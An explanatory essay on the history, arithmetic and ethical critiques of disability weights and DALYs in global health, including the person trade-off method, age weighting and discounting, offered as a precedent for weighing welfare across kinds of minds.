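# Disability weights in global health as a precedent for setting welfare weights across kinds of minds

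## What a disability weight is and what it does to a comparison

A disability weight is a number that measures the severity of a health state, such as moderate depression or blindness, from 0 (full health) to 1 (a loss equal to death). Researchers multiply the weight by the time people spend in the state to get the years of healthy life lost to illness, which they can then add to the years lost to early death. Each lost year of healthy life is one disability-adjusted life year, or DALY. Governments, aid agencies and charities have used DALYs since the 1990s to compare diseases and to judge which treatments are worth their cost. The weights, which have been through three decades of criticism and revision, are also a precedent for weighing the welfare of different kinds of minds against one another.

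### Why the World Bank and WHO wanted one unit

The World Bank's 1993 World Development Report, *Investing in Health*, recommended packages of cost-effective health services for countries at different levels of development. To choose the services in a package, economists have to compare, for example, a measles vaccine with a treatment for hepatitis. *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)* (Turner, Chua and colleagues, 2026) points out that counts of measles cases and failed livers do not allow this comparison. Deaths can be compared across diseases, but counting only deaths leaves out everything that disables people without killing them.

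In 1992 the World Bank commissioned the first Global Burden of Disease study (GBD). Mathers (2020) recounts its history from inside WHO in *History of global burden of disease assessment at the World Health Organization*. Chris Murray at Harvard and Alan Lopez at WHO worked with more than 100 other scientists to estimate the health effects of over 100 diseases and injuries for 1990. The results surprised officials who knew the death statistics. Mental disorders and road traffic accidents were among the leading causes of lost health, along with the expected childhood diseases. Murray and Lopez (1997), in *Global mortality, disability, and the contribution of risk factors*, reported that the leading causes of lost health differed substantially from the leading causes of death.

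According to Homedes's World Bank paper, *The Disability-Adjusted Life Year (DALY)*, the 1993 report used the new unit to measure a population's health and, together with cost-effectiveness, to judge which interventions deserved priority. OHE's *Disability Adjusted Life Years (DALYs) for Decision-Making?* calls the report groundbreaking for both uses.

The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) now leads the GBD. *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* (GBD 2023 Disease and Injury and Risk Factor Collaborators, 2025) presents the current edition, GBD 2023. It puts the world's total at 2.80 billion DALYs in 2023, with a 95% uncertainty interval (the range that holds 95% of the simulated values) from 2.57 to 3.08 billion. The weights table for the previous edition, IHME's *Global Burden of Disease Study 2021 (GBD 2021) Disability Weights*,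 covers 440 health states, including combinations of states. States and diseases do not match one to one. Depression has separate weights for mild, moderate and severe cases, while dengue no longer has its own weights and shares general ones for acute infections.

### The formula

The present calculation has two parts:

DALY = YLL + YLD

YLL = number of deaths × remaining life expectancy at the age of death

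YLD = number of people in the state × disability weight

YLL stands for years of life lost to early death, and YLD for years lived with disability. For a condition that lasts less than a year, analysts also multiply YLD by the fraction of the year the condition lasts. If 1,000 people each have a ten-day illness with a weight of 0.1, together they lose 1,000 × 0.1 × 10/365, or about 2.7 DALYs.

For life expectancy, the GBD takes the longest remaining life expectancy on record in any country at each age. A death at 30 therefore counts the same in a poor country as in a rich one. With local life tables, deaths in countries where people die young would count for less, and the burden of those countries would look smaller for that reason alone. (Until the 2010 edition the GBD also discounted future years and multiplied each year by an age weight.)

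If 1,000 people live for a year with moderate depression, which the GBD weights at 0.396, the total burden is 1,000 × 0.396 = 396 DALYs. Under the GBD 2010 life table, a death between the ages of 30 and 34 adds about 54 DALYs. Dividing 396 by 54 gives 7.3, so the depression counts for about as much as seven deaths at that age.

### A weight as an exchange rate

Epidemiologists can count people with depression, and demographers can estimate years of life lost, but the disability weight for moderate depression, 0.396, comes from people's judgements. The weight sets the rate at which years of illness convert into years of life. Dividing 1 by the weight gives the number of years in a state that equal one year of life lost, which is about two and a half for moderate depression and twenty for a state with a weight of 0.05.

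An error of a given size distorts the estimated burden most when the disability weight is small. If a weight of 0.40 should be 0.42, the estimate is about 5% too low. If a weight of 0.02 should be 0.04, the estimate is half what it should be, and it treats fifty years in the state as equal to one lost year of life when the correct number is twenty-five. Mild conditions are often very common, so changing a weight by 0.02 can change the total by many DALYs.

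The two losses being exchanged also differ in kind. *The disvalue of death in the global burden of disease* (2018) argues that illness happens to a living person, while the years after a death involve no experience and happen to no living person. This is a good reason not to read a total of DALYs as an amount of suffering, or of any other single thing that people undergo. It is a weaker objection to using DALYs to choose between programmes, because a ministry that pays for both antidepressants and trauma surgery has already traded illness against death, whether or not anyone wrote down the rate. A weight between kinds of minds would also be an exchange rate between unlike losses, setting how many bad days for a hen or a digital mind, for example, equal one bad day for a human.

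The sum also depends on judgements other than the weight, such as the choice of life table. Schroeder argues in *Value choices in summary measures of population health* that the value choices in such measures go far beyond those their users generally recognise.

### Cost per DALY averted

Analysts estimate a programme's benefit by comparing the burden with and without it. The difference is the number of DALYs averted. Dividing the extra cost by that number gives the cost per DALY averted, and a lower figure means more health for the money.

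The cost of averting a DALY varies a great deal, even within one disease. A commentary for the Center for Global Development, a think tank, uses published estimates that run from $5 per DALY averted, for treating severe malaria with artesunate instead of quinine, to $188, for expanding antiretroviral treatment for HIV. In its hypothetical example, $1,000 split equally among the four best services for any disease averts 117 DALYs, while the same sum split among the four best services relevant to HIV averts 52.

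A disability weight affects the cost per DALY averted only through the part of the benefit that comes from reducing illness. Suppose a course of therapy costs $100 and spares one person a year of moderate depression. It averts 0.396 DALYs, at about $253 each. If the weight were half as large, the same therapy with the same effect would cost about $505 per DALY averted. The cost per DALY of a treatment that only prevents deaths would not change. Lowering a weight therefore makes programmes that relieve the illness look worse relative to programmes that save lives, without any new evidence about how well either works.

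Whether $505 is too much depends on what else the money could do. *Guiding Health Resource Allocation* (Rao, Walker and colleagues, 2025) explains the usual test. A health system sets a threshold, ideally equal to its current cost of averting one more DALY, and accepts programmes that cost less than that per DALY averted. At a threshold of $500, halving the weight would change the therapy from accepted to rejected.

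### Measuring a burden and deciding who gets money

A disease that causes a tenth of the burden should not necessarily get a tenth of the money. Rao and colleagues show why with an invented example of four interventions, each for a different disease. For each intervention, they compute the net DALYs averted, which is the number of DALYs it averts minus the number that the same money could have averted elsewhere in the system.

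| Intervention | Burden of its disease (DALYs) | Cost per DALY averted | Net DALYs averted, threshold $500 | Net DALYs averted, threshold $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000,000 | $300 | 160,000 | −200,000 |
| 2 | 2,000,000 | $1,000 | −56,000 | −224,000 |
| 3 | 1,500,000 | $80 | 157,500 | 112,500 |
| 4 | 3,000,000 | $100 | 30,000 | 18,750 |

Intervention 1 would cost $120 million and avert 400,000 DALYs. At a threshold of $500 per DALY, the same money could avert 240,000 DALYs elsewhere, so funding the intervention would produce a net gain of 160,000. In a poorer system, where averting a DALY costs $200, the money could avert 600,000 elsewhere. Funding intervention 1 there would produce a net loss of 200,000, even though it treats the disease with the largest burden of the four. Intervention 3 treats the disease with the smallest burden and does well in both systems.

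Comparisons of disease burden with spending are common. Murray and Lopez compared developing countries' share of the burden in 1990, almost 90%, with those countries' 10% share of health spending. A 2026 analysis, *Tracking funding disparities in global health aid with machine learning*, finds that HIV/AIDS and other sexually transmitted infections account for 6% of the global burden but received 34% of health aid. Kristin Voigt and Nicholas King argued in 2017 that spending need not match burden. On that view, a gap this large does not by itself show that donors have made a mistake. The 2026 analysis likewise treats the gap as a description, since donors may have good reasons not to fund diseases in proportion to their burden, such as stopping contagion or helping the worst off.

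Some philosophers defend a link between burden and money, at least for research. Philip Kitcher's "fair-share principle" would fund research on each disease in proportion to the suffering it causes, regardless of how tractable the disease is. Wang (2026), in *On the Unfairness of the ‘Fair-share Principle’ for Health Research*, tests the principle against 2019 GBD figures. Back and neck pain together made up 3.37% of global DALYs, and malaria and tuberculosis together 3.8%, so strict proportion would give the two pairs almost equal research budgets. A typical person with back pain loses far less health than a typical person with malaria, but back and neck pain affect so many more people that the totals are close.

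Millum, in *Should health research funding be proportional to the burden of disease?*, keeps the idea of proportional funding but gives extra weight to the burdens of people who are worse off. Voorhoeve, in *Healthy Nails versus Long Lives*, examines a 2006 proposal by a Dutch advisory council that went further. It would rule out public money for minor burdens and rank the remaining treatments by cost-effectiveness, adjusted for severity. Rules like these depend more on disability weights than plain cost-effectiveness does. If the weight also serves as the measure of severity, setting it too low for a condition puts its patients at a disadvantage twice, because treating them seems to avert few DALYs and because they do not seem badly off.

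### How DALYs differ from QALYs

Health economists had a similar unit, the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), two decades before the DALY. It multiplies a year of life by its health-related quality, where 1 is perfect health and 0 is being dead. A treatment's benefit is measured in QALYs gained or DALYs averted. The DALY's developers described their unit as "a variant of QALYs which have been standardized for comparative use", and some analysts convert between the two by taking the disability weight as one minus the quality weight. Turner and colleagues caution against this shortcut. When researchers in Belgium mapped quality weights onto GBD disability weights, worse scores on one scale went with worse scores on the other, but the relation was not linear.

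Quality weights usually come from surveys in the country concerned and include effects on daily living as well as health in the narrow sense. Disability weights are the same worldwide, and since the 2010 revision they cover only losses of health. A quality weight can fall below zero for states that people judge worse than being dead, whereas a disability weight cannot exceed 1. To account for deaths, a QALY analysis compares how long people live with and without a treatment, while a DALY analysis counts the years between a death and a reference lifespan. Analysts use QALYs mostly in richer countries and DALYs mostly in poorer ones, though many middle-income countries are moving to QALYs.

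### Four questions for any set of weights

Anyone setting weights has to decide what the weights measure, how to put the question to people, whom to ask, and whether one set fits everyone. Since 1993, the GBD has changed its approach to the first three but has kept a single universal set.

The weight given to blindness depends heavily on whether it measures lost health or lost welfare. GBD weights have measured lost health since 2010, and blindness can get a low weight on that definition because a blind person may be in excellent health. A weight for lost welfare could be much higher, particularly where blind people cannot easily find work or get around. Turner and colleagues report that critics of the narrower, health-based definition think it undervalues permanent disabilities such as blindness.

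Researchers can ask the question in several ways. In a time trade-off, respondents say how many years of life they would give up to be free of a condition. In a standard gamble, they say what risk of death they would accept for a cure. A person trade-off asks how many people must be helped in one way to do as much good as helping a fixed number in another. A paired comparison asks only which of two described people is healthier. This is by far the easiest question to answer, but the answers don't show how far either person's state is from death, so researchers need a further step, the anchor, to place the states on the scale where death equals 1. The choice of method affects the result. Standard gambles and time trade-offs persistently give different values for the same states, and one proposed explanation is that people are not neutral about risks to their own lifespan.

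Researchers can ask health professionals, patients or the general public to value a condition. Patients know what the condition is like, but they also adapt to it. People who become paraplegic suffer badly at first but often less as the years pass, which outsiders tend not to foresee. The public may therefore give a condition a higher weight than patients do, and it is not obvious which group is mistaken. Many agencies that use QALYs ask members of the public to value general descriptions of health, and ask patients which description fits them.

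The GBD uses one set of disability weights for every country. This makes countries comparable and spares poor countries the cost of their own surveys. It also assumes that a condition is equally bad everywhere, which is hard to believe of blindness if one country has guide dogs and screen readers and another has neither. Respondents in very different countries gave similar answers in the surveys for the 2010 edition, which supports using a single set. Critics reply that the answers may have been similar because the question was narrow, since people in Bangladesh and the United States can agree on which of two strangers is healthier and still disagree about how much an illness would damage a life where they live.

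## The first weights: expert panels and the person trade-off

The DALYs in the World Bank's 1993 report used only six disability weights. *Quantifying the burden of disease* (Murray, 1994) set out the six classes of disability, each with its own weight, and the researchers sorted the lasting effects of every disease into these classes.

| Class | Description | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Limited ability to perform at least one activity in one area of life | 0.096 |
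| 2 | Limited ability to perform most activities in one area | 0.220 |
| 3 | Limited ability to perform most activities in two or more areas | 0.400 |
| 4 | Limited ability to perform most activities in all four areas | 0.600 |
| 5 | Needs help with tasks such as preparing meals, shopping or housework | 0.810 |
| 6 | Needs help with eating, personal hygiene or using the toilet | 0.920 |

The four areas were recreation, education, procreation and occupation. "Limited" meant half of full activity, a cut-off that OHE calls arbitrary.

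The weights came from a group of public health practitioners, none of whom had worked on the estimates of how common, long-lasting or deadly the diseases were. Each member picked a number between 0 and 1 for every class, and the organisers averaged the numbers. This was quick, but members could pick a number without thinking about the trade-off it implied. A weight of 0.6 for class 4, for example, makes five years in that class as bad as three lost years of life.

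The classes also worked badly for children. A healthy toddler needs help eating and using the toilet, which is the definition of class 6. Murray gave this problem as the main reason for changing the descriptions in the next edition.

### The 1996 panel

The revised weights, published in 1996, came from a meeting of health professionals at WHO in Geneva in August 1995. Haagsma, Polinder and colleagues (2014), in *Review of disability weight studies*, report that the panel had ten medical experts. The members came from every region of the world and knew the conditions through their work, but had none of the conditions themselves.

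The panel valued 22 "indicator conditions" that covered different kinds of ill health. Some were mainly physical, such as blindness and the loss of a leg below the knee. Others were psychiatric, painful or reproductive. Vitiligo on the face, a patchy loss of skin colour, mattered mostly for its social consequences. Each condition had a short definition. Blindness, for example, meant being unable to distinguish the fingers of a hand three metres away.

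Murray had written in 1994 that the weights measured disability (lost function), not handicap (the social disadvantage that follows from it). The 1996 panel was told to imagine the average person with a condition and the average social response to it. Murray now placed the weights "somewhere between disability and handicap". The weight for blindness therefore included some of the difficulty caused by other people and the surroundings, but nobody specified how much.

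For each condition, every panel member answered two person trade-off questions and then adjusted the answers until both implied the same weight. The members with the highest and lowest values explained their reasons to the group, while a facilitator challenged members on their values. Everyone could then revise their values in private, and the median became the group's weight.

The panel still had to weight several hundred conditions, far too many for this procedure. The researchers divided the scale from 0 to 1 into seven classes, again arbitrarily, and used the indicator conditions as reference points.

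| Class | Range | Weight used | Indicator conditions in the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00–0.02 | 0.01 | Vitiligo on the face, low weight for height |
| 2 | 0.02–0.12 | 0.07 | Severe anaemia, watery diarrhoea, severe sore throat |
| 3 | 0.12–0.24 | 0.18 | Angina, rheumatoid arthritis, infertility, erectile dysfunction, broken forearm in a cast |
| 4 | 0.24–0.36 | 0.30 | Deafness, loss of a leg below the knee |
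| 5 | 0.36–0.50 | 0.43 | Down's syndrome, mild intellectual disability, recto-vaginal fistula |
| 6 | 0.50–0.70 | 0.60 | Paraplegia, blindness, major depression |
| 7 | 0.70–1.00 | 0.85 | Quadriplegia, dementia, active psychosis, severe migraine |

For each remaining condition, the panel estimated what share of patients belonged in each class. Suppose it put 35% of patients in class 1, 15% in each of classes 2, 3 and 4, 10% in class 5, and 5% in each of classes 6 and 7. Multiplying each share by its class's weight and adding the results gives a disability weight of about 0.20. Where treatment changed a condition's severity, the panel made a separate estimate for treated patients. A later WHO guide, *The Global Burden of Disease concept*, lists weights of 0.60 for untreated major depression and 0.30 for treated. For blindness from trachoma, an eye infection, it lists 0.60 untreated and 0.49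 treated.

Haagsma and colleagues count 483 health states in the 1996 set. The panel answered the trade-off questions for only 22 conditions, so more than 95% of the weights came from its sorting. The panel often had to guess how severity varied among patients because nobody had the data.

Using one weight per class also restricted the scores. No condition could score above 0.85, even if every patient was in the worst class, and none could score below 0.01. Everything in class 2 counted as 0.07, although the class covered a sixfold range, from 0.02 to 0.12.

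### The two trade-off questions

In both questions, the respondent imagines being a decision-maker who can fund only one of two programmes. One programme is the same in both questions and extends the lives of 1,000 healthy people by exactly one year, after which they all die. Without it, they die today.

In the life-extension question, the alternative is to extend the lives of N blind people by one year. They too will die today without help. The respondent says how large N must be for the two programmes to be equally good. If blindness has a disability weight w, a year lived blind counts as 1 − w of a healthy year, so the programmes are equal when N × (1 − w) = 1,000. Rearranging gives:

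Disability weight = 1 − 1,000/N

In the cure question, the alternative is to cure M blind people. They will live for exactly one year whatever happens, and the cure lets them spend it in perfect health. Each cure gains w of a healthy year, so the programmes are equal when M × w = 1,000, which gives:

Disability weight = 1,000/M

A weight of 0.6 for blindness therefore corresponds to N = 2,500 and M of about 1,667. Giving 1,000 healthy people another year of life is then as good as giving 2,500 blind people another year of life, or curing about 1,667 blind people for a year.

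The two formulas can be combined into one condition, 1,000/N + 1,000/M = 1. Once someone has answered one question, the condition fixes the answer to the other. The organisers gave each panel member an equivalence table that matched up the answers. Some of the pairs are:

| Disability weight | N, blind people whose lives are extended | M, blind people cured |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | No number is large enough |
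| 0.09 | 1,100 | 11,000 |
| 0.2 | 1,250 | 5,000 |
| 0.5 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 0.6 | 2,500 | 1,667 |
| 0.9 | 10,000 | 1,111 |

The adjustment is small for many answers. Someone who answers 1,500 to the life-extension question and 2,500 to the cure question has given weights of 0.33 and 0.40, and could settle on a weight between them without much discomfort.

Someone who thinks blind and sighted people have an equal claim to rescue would answer N = 1,000, which implies a weight of 0. To answer the cure question consistently, they would have to say that no number of cures is worth a year of life for 1,000 people, which hardly anyone believes. To reconcile the two answers, they must either say that blindness is harmless or agree that saving a blind person is worth less than saving a sighted one.

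This is inconsistent only if the sole aim is to produce as much health as possible, measured in years of life multiplied by their quality. A person who also cares about treating people equally when their lives are at stake can answer 1,000 to one question and 5,000 to the other without contradiction.

### Arnesen and Nord's objections

At its first meeting, in Rotterdam in May 1998, a European project on disability weights trained the visiting researchers in the GBD method. Two of the Norwegian participants, Trude Arnesen and Erik Nord, left convinced that the method was seriously flawed. They made their case in *The value of DALY life*, published in the BMJ in 1999.

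Their ethical objection was that the method presupposes that disabled people's lives are worth less than other people's. The life-extension question requires N to be at least 1,000, and any answer above 1,000 means that saving a disabled person counts for less. Trainees could give equal weight by answering 1,000, but according to OHE's account, the instructors told them to value saving healthy people more highly, since equal values "implied that being disabled is as good as being non-disabled".

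Arnesen and Nord also objected that requiring consistent answers creates the weights. They described an expert who values blind and sighted lives equally, which gives blindness a weight of 0. The same expert thinks that curing 5,000 people of blindness is as good as extending 1,000 healthy lives, which gives a weight of 0.2. Under pressure to make the two agree, the expert might change the answers to extending 1,100 blind lives and curing 11,000 people, both of which give a weight of about 0.09. The expert believed neither answer at the start. Arnesen and Nord called such weights artefacts and proposed dropping the life-extension question.

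In this example, the compromise cuts the weight for blindness from 0.2 to 0.09, so a programme that cures blindness would avert less than half as many DALYs for the same money. An expert who wants to treat blind people equally ends up making their condition look trivial, which disadvantages blind people who are waiting for a cure.

Arnesen and Nord also surveyed the other 11 participants they regarded as trainees, and reported that they shared these impressions. Marie-Louise Essink-Bot and colleagues, the Dutch researchers who had organised the meeting, objected in the BMJ that 20 participants and an adviser had attended and that nobody had surveyed the organisers. Arnesen and Nord answered that the people running a training session could hardly report what it was like to be trained, and that all six visiting teams had had problems with the method. The survey is weak evidence because it was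 small and two committed critics ran it, but the arithmetic of the blindness example does not depend on it.

Nygaard, who took part in another valuation exercise, gave a similar account in 2000. People in her meeting had resisted weighing saving some people's lives against improving the health of others. She also hinted that the answers may have fallen into two clusters. If so, the median could have been a value that hardly anyone on the panel held.

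### Paraplegia and the question of whom to save

If Arnesen and Nord are right, people will value disabled and healthy lives equally when deciding whom to save, even if they think the disability is a serious loss. Damschroder, Roberts and colleagues tested something very close to this in *Trading people versus trading time* (2005). They interviewed members of the public in and around a small city in the American Midwest, many at an airport or a laundromat, and asked them to think aloud as they answered.

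One group of 22 people began with a time trade-off. They heard about two 30-year-old friends, one who would live 50 more years with paraplegia and one who would live fewer years in perfect health. The interviewer varied the healthy friend's remaining years until the respondent found it hard to say which friend was better off. If that happened at 40 years, the respondent valued a year with paraplegia at 0.8 of a healthy year. A respondent who wanted only to maximise health should then have been indifferent between saving 100 healthy people and saving 125 people with paraplegia.

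The same respondents later said directly how many people with paraplegia they would have to cure of a deadly infection for it to be as good as curing 100 previously healthy people. Ninety-one percent placed equal value on saving the two groups, but the time trade-offs implied equal value in only 25% of cases. The median prediction from the time trade-offs was 130 people, and the median actual answer was 100.

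The respondents' explanations were consistent with the numerical results. During the life-saving question, 68% raised considerations other than total health, usually that the lives were equal. Only 5% did so during the time trade-off. One woman said she would prefer less than a day in perfect health to 50 years with paraplegia, but she thought it equally important to save people with and without paraplegia. Another respondent explained the difference by saying that the time trade-off was about quality of life and the life-saving question was about who was more worthy of saving.

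A separate group of 22 answered a question closer to the cure question, comparing saving 100 healthy people with treating spinal injuries to prevent paraplegia. The median respondent thought preventing 135 cases was as good as saving the 100 lives. The time trade-offs predicted 176, but the difference was not statistically significant. Hardly anyone mentioned equality here.

With these medians, the GBD formulas give paraplegia a weight of 0 from the choice between two groups of dying people and about 0.74 from the choice between preventing paraplegia and saving lives, a gap that covers most of the scale. The exact size of the gap is unreliable, because different people answered the two questions and the groups were small. Even on the same time trade-off, the two groups' medians imply weights of 0.23 and 0.57. Damschroder and colleagues also suspect that the prospect of a new spinal injury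 led people to dwell on the initial shock. But the near-unanimity in the choice between two groups of dying people is hard to dismiss, and the paper cites several earlier studies in which the typical respondent valued saving people with paraplegia as much, or nearly as much, as saving others.

The Dutch researchers, Essink-Bot and colleagues, conceded that the life-extension and cure questions need not produce the same values, since "these are simply different questions". That removes the justification for making respondents reconcile their answers.

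### Murray and Acharya's defence, and the panels that repeated the exercise

Murray and Acharya defended the DALY against earlier critics in 1997. They reported that group after group, after deliberating, preferred to extend the lives of healthy people over those of people in worse health. If so, the equal answers people gave at an airport or a laundromat may be first reactions that they would change after deliberating.

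Deliberation can improve a valuation, and the philosopher Norman Daniels argued in 1998 that valuation exercises should lead people through reasons and arguments, because someone who learns that a moral belief was mistaken ought to be grateful. But deliberation in the GBD protocol included making two answers agree under a rule that assumes health should be maximised. Under that rule, anyone who thought disability was bad would end up preferring to save healthy people, whether or not the discussion had persuaded them. Distinguishing persuasion from pressure would require each person's answers from before the reconciliation. OHE reviewed the literature in 2002 and found that nobody had published those answers, or even the spread of the final values.

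*The burden of disease and injury in the United States 1996* (Michaud, McKenna and colleagues, 2006), which Murray co-authored, supplied some of the missing numbers. Michaud and colleagues recruited 35 volunteers from federal agencies, state health departments and charities such as the American Heart Association, and divided them into four small groups. The volunteers followed the GBD protocol with both trade-off questions. The paper compares their results with those of 192 people who had done the exercise elsewhere.

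| Condition | US median (35 people) | US standard deviation | Median elsewhere (192 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watery diarrhoea | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Infertility | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Below-the-knee amputation | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Blindness | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| Paraplegia | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| Major depression | 0.89 | 0.23 | 0.81 |
| Quadriplegia | 0.93 | 0.09 | 0.91 |

Individuals disagreed a lot. For blindness, the standard deviation was 0.25, half the median. But the panels' medians correlated strongly across 19 conditions, with correlations between pairs of panels ranging from 0.82 to 0.99. The panels included groups from Japan, Brazil, Mexico, the Netherlands and the Maghreb. Michaud and colleagues concluded that it was reasonable to use the GBD weights for the United States.

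The high correlation between panels is good evidence that panels of this kind produce similar rankings, but weaker evidence that the weights are right. The list runs from vitiligo to quadriplegia, and almost any group will put those two at opposite ends, which contributes a lot to a high correlation. The correlation is also a poor measure of proportional differences at the mild end, where the US volunteers gave infertility a third of the weight that other panels gave it. Nor can the panels' agreement show whether the forced reconciliation shaped the answers, because every panel used the same protocol and any push towards the middle in Geneva would have occurred in Atlanta as well.

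The panels also consisted largely of people from the health professions. Some studies that included people outside these professions found less agreement. Haagsma and colleagues report a study in Zimbabwe in which the rankings of health professionals and the general population had a correlation of only 0.32, too weak to distinguish from chance with 22 conditions. In Burkina Faso, medical experts gave significantly lower weights than lay people to five of the nine states studied. In another study, 241 professionals, policymakers, people with disabilities and carers in several countries ranked 17 conditions, and the average correlation between the groups' rankings was 0.76. That is fairly high, but a shared ranking does not show how many years of a condition equal a year of life.

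### Counting a disabled year as less than a full year

Dropping the life-extension question would have answered the complaint about forced consistency, but not the complaint that DALYs devalue disabled people's lives. The second complaint arises from how analysts use the weights, whatever question produced them.

Suppose a treatment saves a sighted person who then lives for another 30 years in full health. It averts 30 DALYs. If the same treatment saves a blind person with the same life expectancy, and the analyst counts the blindness at 0.6, that person goes on to lose 30 × 0.6 = 18 healthy years, so the treatment averts only 12. With a weight of 0.2 it would avert 24. Only a weight of 0 gives the full 30. It makes no difference whether the weight came from a person trade-off, a time trade-off or any other method. (This arithmetic is also behind later legal claims that such measures discriminate.)

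Estimates of disease burden do not have this feature. They count the same number of years of life lost (YLL) for a blind person's death as for a sighted person's death at the same age, because the YLL calculation ignores the person's health. A difference between the two arises when someone uses the weights to decide whose life to pay to extend.

Essink-Bot and colleagues rejected the charge of devaluation. They wrote that the weights reflect how severe a condition is, and that without them preventing or curing a disability would have no measured benefit, which would really discriminate against disabled people. They are right that a weight of 0 is no solution. Curing blindness would then avert no DALYs, and a ministry that relied on the measure would never pay for cataract surgery. But needing the weight to value cures doesn't show that the same weight should also reduce the value of saving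 a blind person's life.

Murray and Acharya had noticed that no single disability weight favours disabled people both in decisions about extending life and in decisions about prevention and rehabilitation. They were discussing whether a weight should describe a condition as people first experience it or after they have adapted. Some critics, including Anand and Hanson, wanted lower weights where people had the means to cope. Murray and Acharya pointed out that lower weights would make it more cost-effective to extend the lives of people with paraplegia, but much less cost-effective to prevent paraplegia or rehabilitate patients. Higher weights would have the opposite effects.

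In *The Global Burden of Disease concept*, WHO answered that a weight does not imply any value for the person who has the condition. A weight of 0.57 for paraplegia means, for example, that society would prefer a person to live three years with paraplegia and then die rather than live one year in good health and then die. It does not mean that someone with paraplegia is "half dead". This reading is reasonable, but it compares two possible lives for the same person. The life-extension question compared different people, some of whom would die so that others could live, so the Geneva panel cannot have had WHO's reading in mind when it answered. Health budgets also involve choices between different people, and the 30 and the 12 appear in those choices.

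One remedy would be to apply the disability weight only when a programme prevents or cures a condition, and to count every year of life saved in full, whoever lives it. This would match what most of Damschroder's respondents said. But suppose a hospital saves a blind man who would have died today, giving him one more year, and also restores his sight for that year. The rescue counts as 1 and the cure as 0.6, for a total of 1.6. Saving a sighted man for a year counts as 1. In both cases a person who was about to die gets one healthy year, but the first case scores 60% more. A ministry could accept this on the ground that the blind man had two needs and the hospital met both, but its total would no longer be a count of healthy years.

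## Weights by age, and the stillbirths that were not counted

The first GBD weighted people's years by age as well as by health. A year of life at 25 counted as about one and a half years, and a year at age two as less than a third of a year. The study also discounted future years at 3% a year. Both adjustments applied to years lost to death and years lived in illness, so they affected every comparison between diseases of children and adults.

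### The age weight and the discount

For a year lived at age x, the formula was:

Age weight = C × x × e^(−βx), with β = 0.04

C scales the whole curve. *Incorporating Deaths Near the Time of Birth* (Jamison and colleagues, 2006) uses 0.16243, which keeps the world's total burden in 1990 the same with and without age weights. The curve starts at 0 at birth, peaks at age 1/β, or 25, and then falls slowly.

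| Age | Weight of one year |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 1.09 |
| 25 | 1.49 |
| 40 | 1.31 |
| 60 | 0.88 |
| 80 | 0.53 |

Under the discount, a year of life t years in the future counted as e^(−0.03t) of a present year. A year 23 years ahead counted for half, and a year 50 years ahead for about 22%.

Murray weighted years of life by age because the young and the elderly depend on adults. In a 1997 defence that Schroeder quotes, Murray and Acharya argued that the well-being of some age groups is "instrumental in making society flourish". Others have argued that the weights are fair across a whole life, since everyone who reaches old age has been 25 and extra weight on that year favours no one in the long run. That argument does not apply to a child who dies at three, before reaching the years that get extra weight.

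Another weakness of the appeal to dependence is that people depend on someone because of their role, not their age. A nurse with three children supports more people than a man of the same age who lives alone, yet the formula gives both the same weight. Murray had ruled that age and sex were the only personal characteristics, apart from health, that could affect the calculation. This excluded income and occupation but left age as a rough stand-in for usefulness to others. If usefulness justifies counting someone's year for more, it is hard to see why age should be the only measure of it.

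Murray's main reason for discounting future health was that, without it, people alive now might have to make excessive sacrifices for future generations. Eradicating a disease, for example, benefits everyone who will ever live, and without a discount those benefits could outweigh almost any sacrifice made now. Other economists worry that it would always be better to postpone spending if a health budget can earn interest and buy more health next year, and next year's health counts as much as this year's.

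Schroeder shows that a prediction can also justify the same 3% rate. An analyst might discount a vaccine's benefits by 3% a year because there is a 3% chance each year that someone will invent a cheap cure and make the vaccine unnecessary. Another might use 3% because they believe people owe more to their contemporaries. Their spreadsheets would be identical, but the first analyst is making a forecast and the second, like Murray, is making an ethical claim.

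In *Disability-Adjusted Life Years*, Anand and Hanson (1997) called the basis of the DALY flawed and the implications of both adjustments unacceptable. They also objected that the DALY's supporters did not distinguish measuring ill health from allocating money, which need different information. Age weights are based on social roles, so they do not belong in a measurement of how ill people are. A fever is no milder because the patient is four. Whether a clinic should treat a parent first is a question about allocation, and it depends on facts that a burden estimate leaves out, such as who is poor. Anand and Hanson concluded that allocating money to minimise total DALYs would be inequitable.

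WHO's table of years lost per death shows what the two adjustments did for males.

| Age at death | DALYs with both adjustments | DALYs with neither |
|---|---|---|
| Newborn | 33.27 | 79.94 |
| 20–24 | 33.84 | 57.95 |

Age weighting and discounting together made a newborn boy's death count for slightly less than the death of a man in his early twenties. Without either adjustment, the newborn's death counts for 38% more. With age weights alone, it would still count for about 37% more, because the boy loses his highly weighted teens as well as his low-weighted early childhood. With discounting alone, it would count for about 10% more. Only the combination reverses the order, because the boy's first years have low age weights and his highly weighted adult years are distant enough for the discount to shrink them.

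### Malnutrition and depression change places

Arnesen and Kapiriri (2004), in *Can the value choices in DALYs influence global priority-setting?*, tested how much such choices could change a ranking. They recalculated the burden of major depression and of developmental disability due to malnutrition, using different age weights, disability weights and discount rates. They took the formulas and data from WHO publications and a survey of international health workers.

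Depression accounted for 86% of the two conditions' combined burden under the standard values and 10% under the alternative values, with developmental disability making up the rest. The ratio of depression's burden to that of developmental disability fell from about six to one ninth, a 55-fold change.

Removing the age weights and the discount can explain only a small part of this. Their removal would matter most if the developmental damage began at birth and lasted a lifetime, while the depression came in short episodes at 25. The damage would then count as 80 years instead of about 33, and each year of depression as 1 instead of about 1.5. That changes the ratio by a factor of about 3.6. Unless the alternative age weights favoured young children, the remaining factor of 15 must have come mainly from the disability weights. Arnesen and Kapiriri examined how a condition's disability weight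 depends on its description and on the number of new cases. A loose description of depression includes many mild cases, so a weight that fits severe depression will exaggerate the total.

The exercise shows that value choices can reverse a ranking, but not how often they do so among the more than 100 causes in the GBD. This pair is unusually sensitive to age weights because one condition begins in early childhood and the other mostly affects adults. Because the two shares must add up to 100%, any rise in one also appears as an equal fall in the other. A sensitivity analysis also cannot establish which ranking is right.

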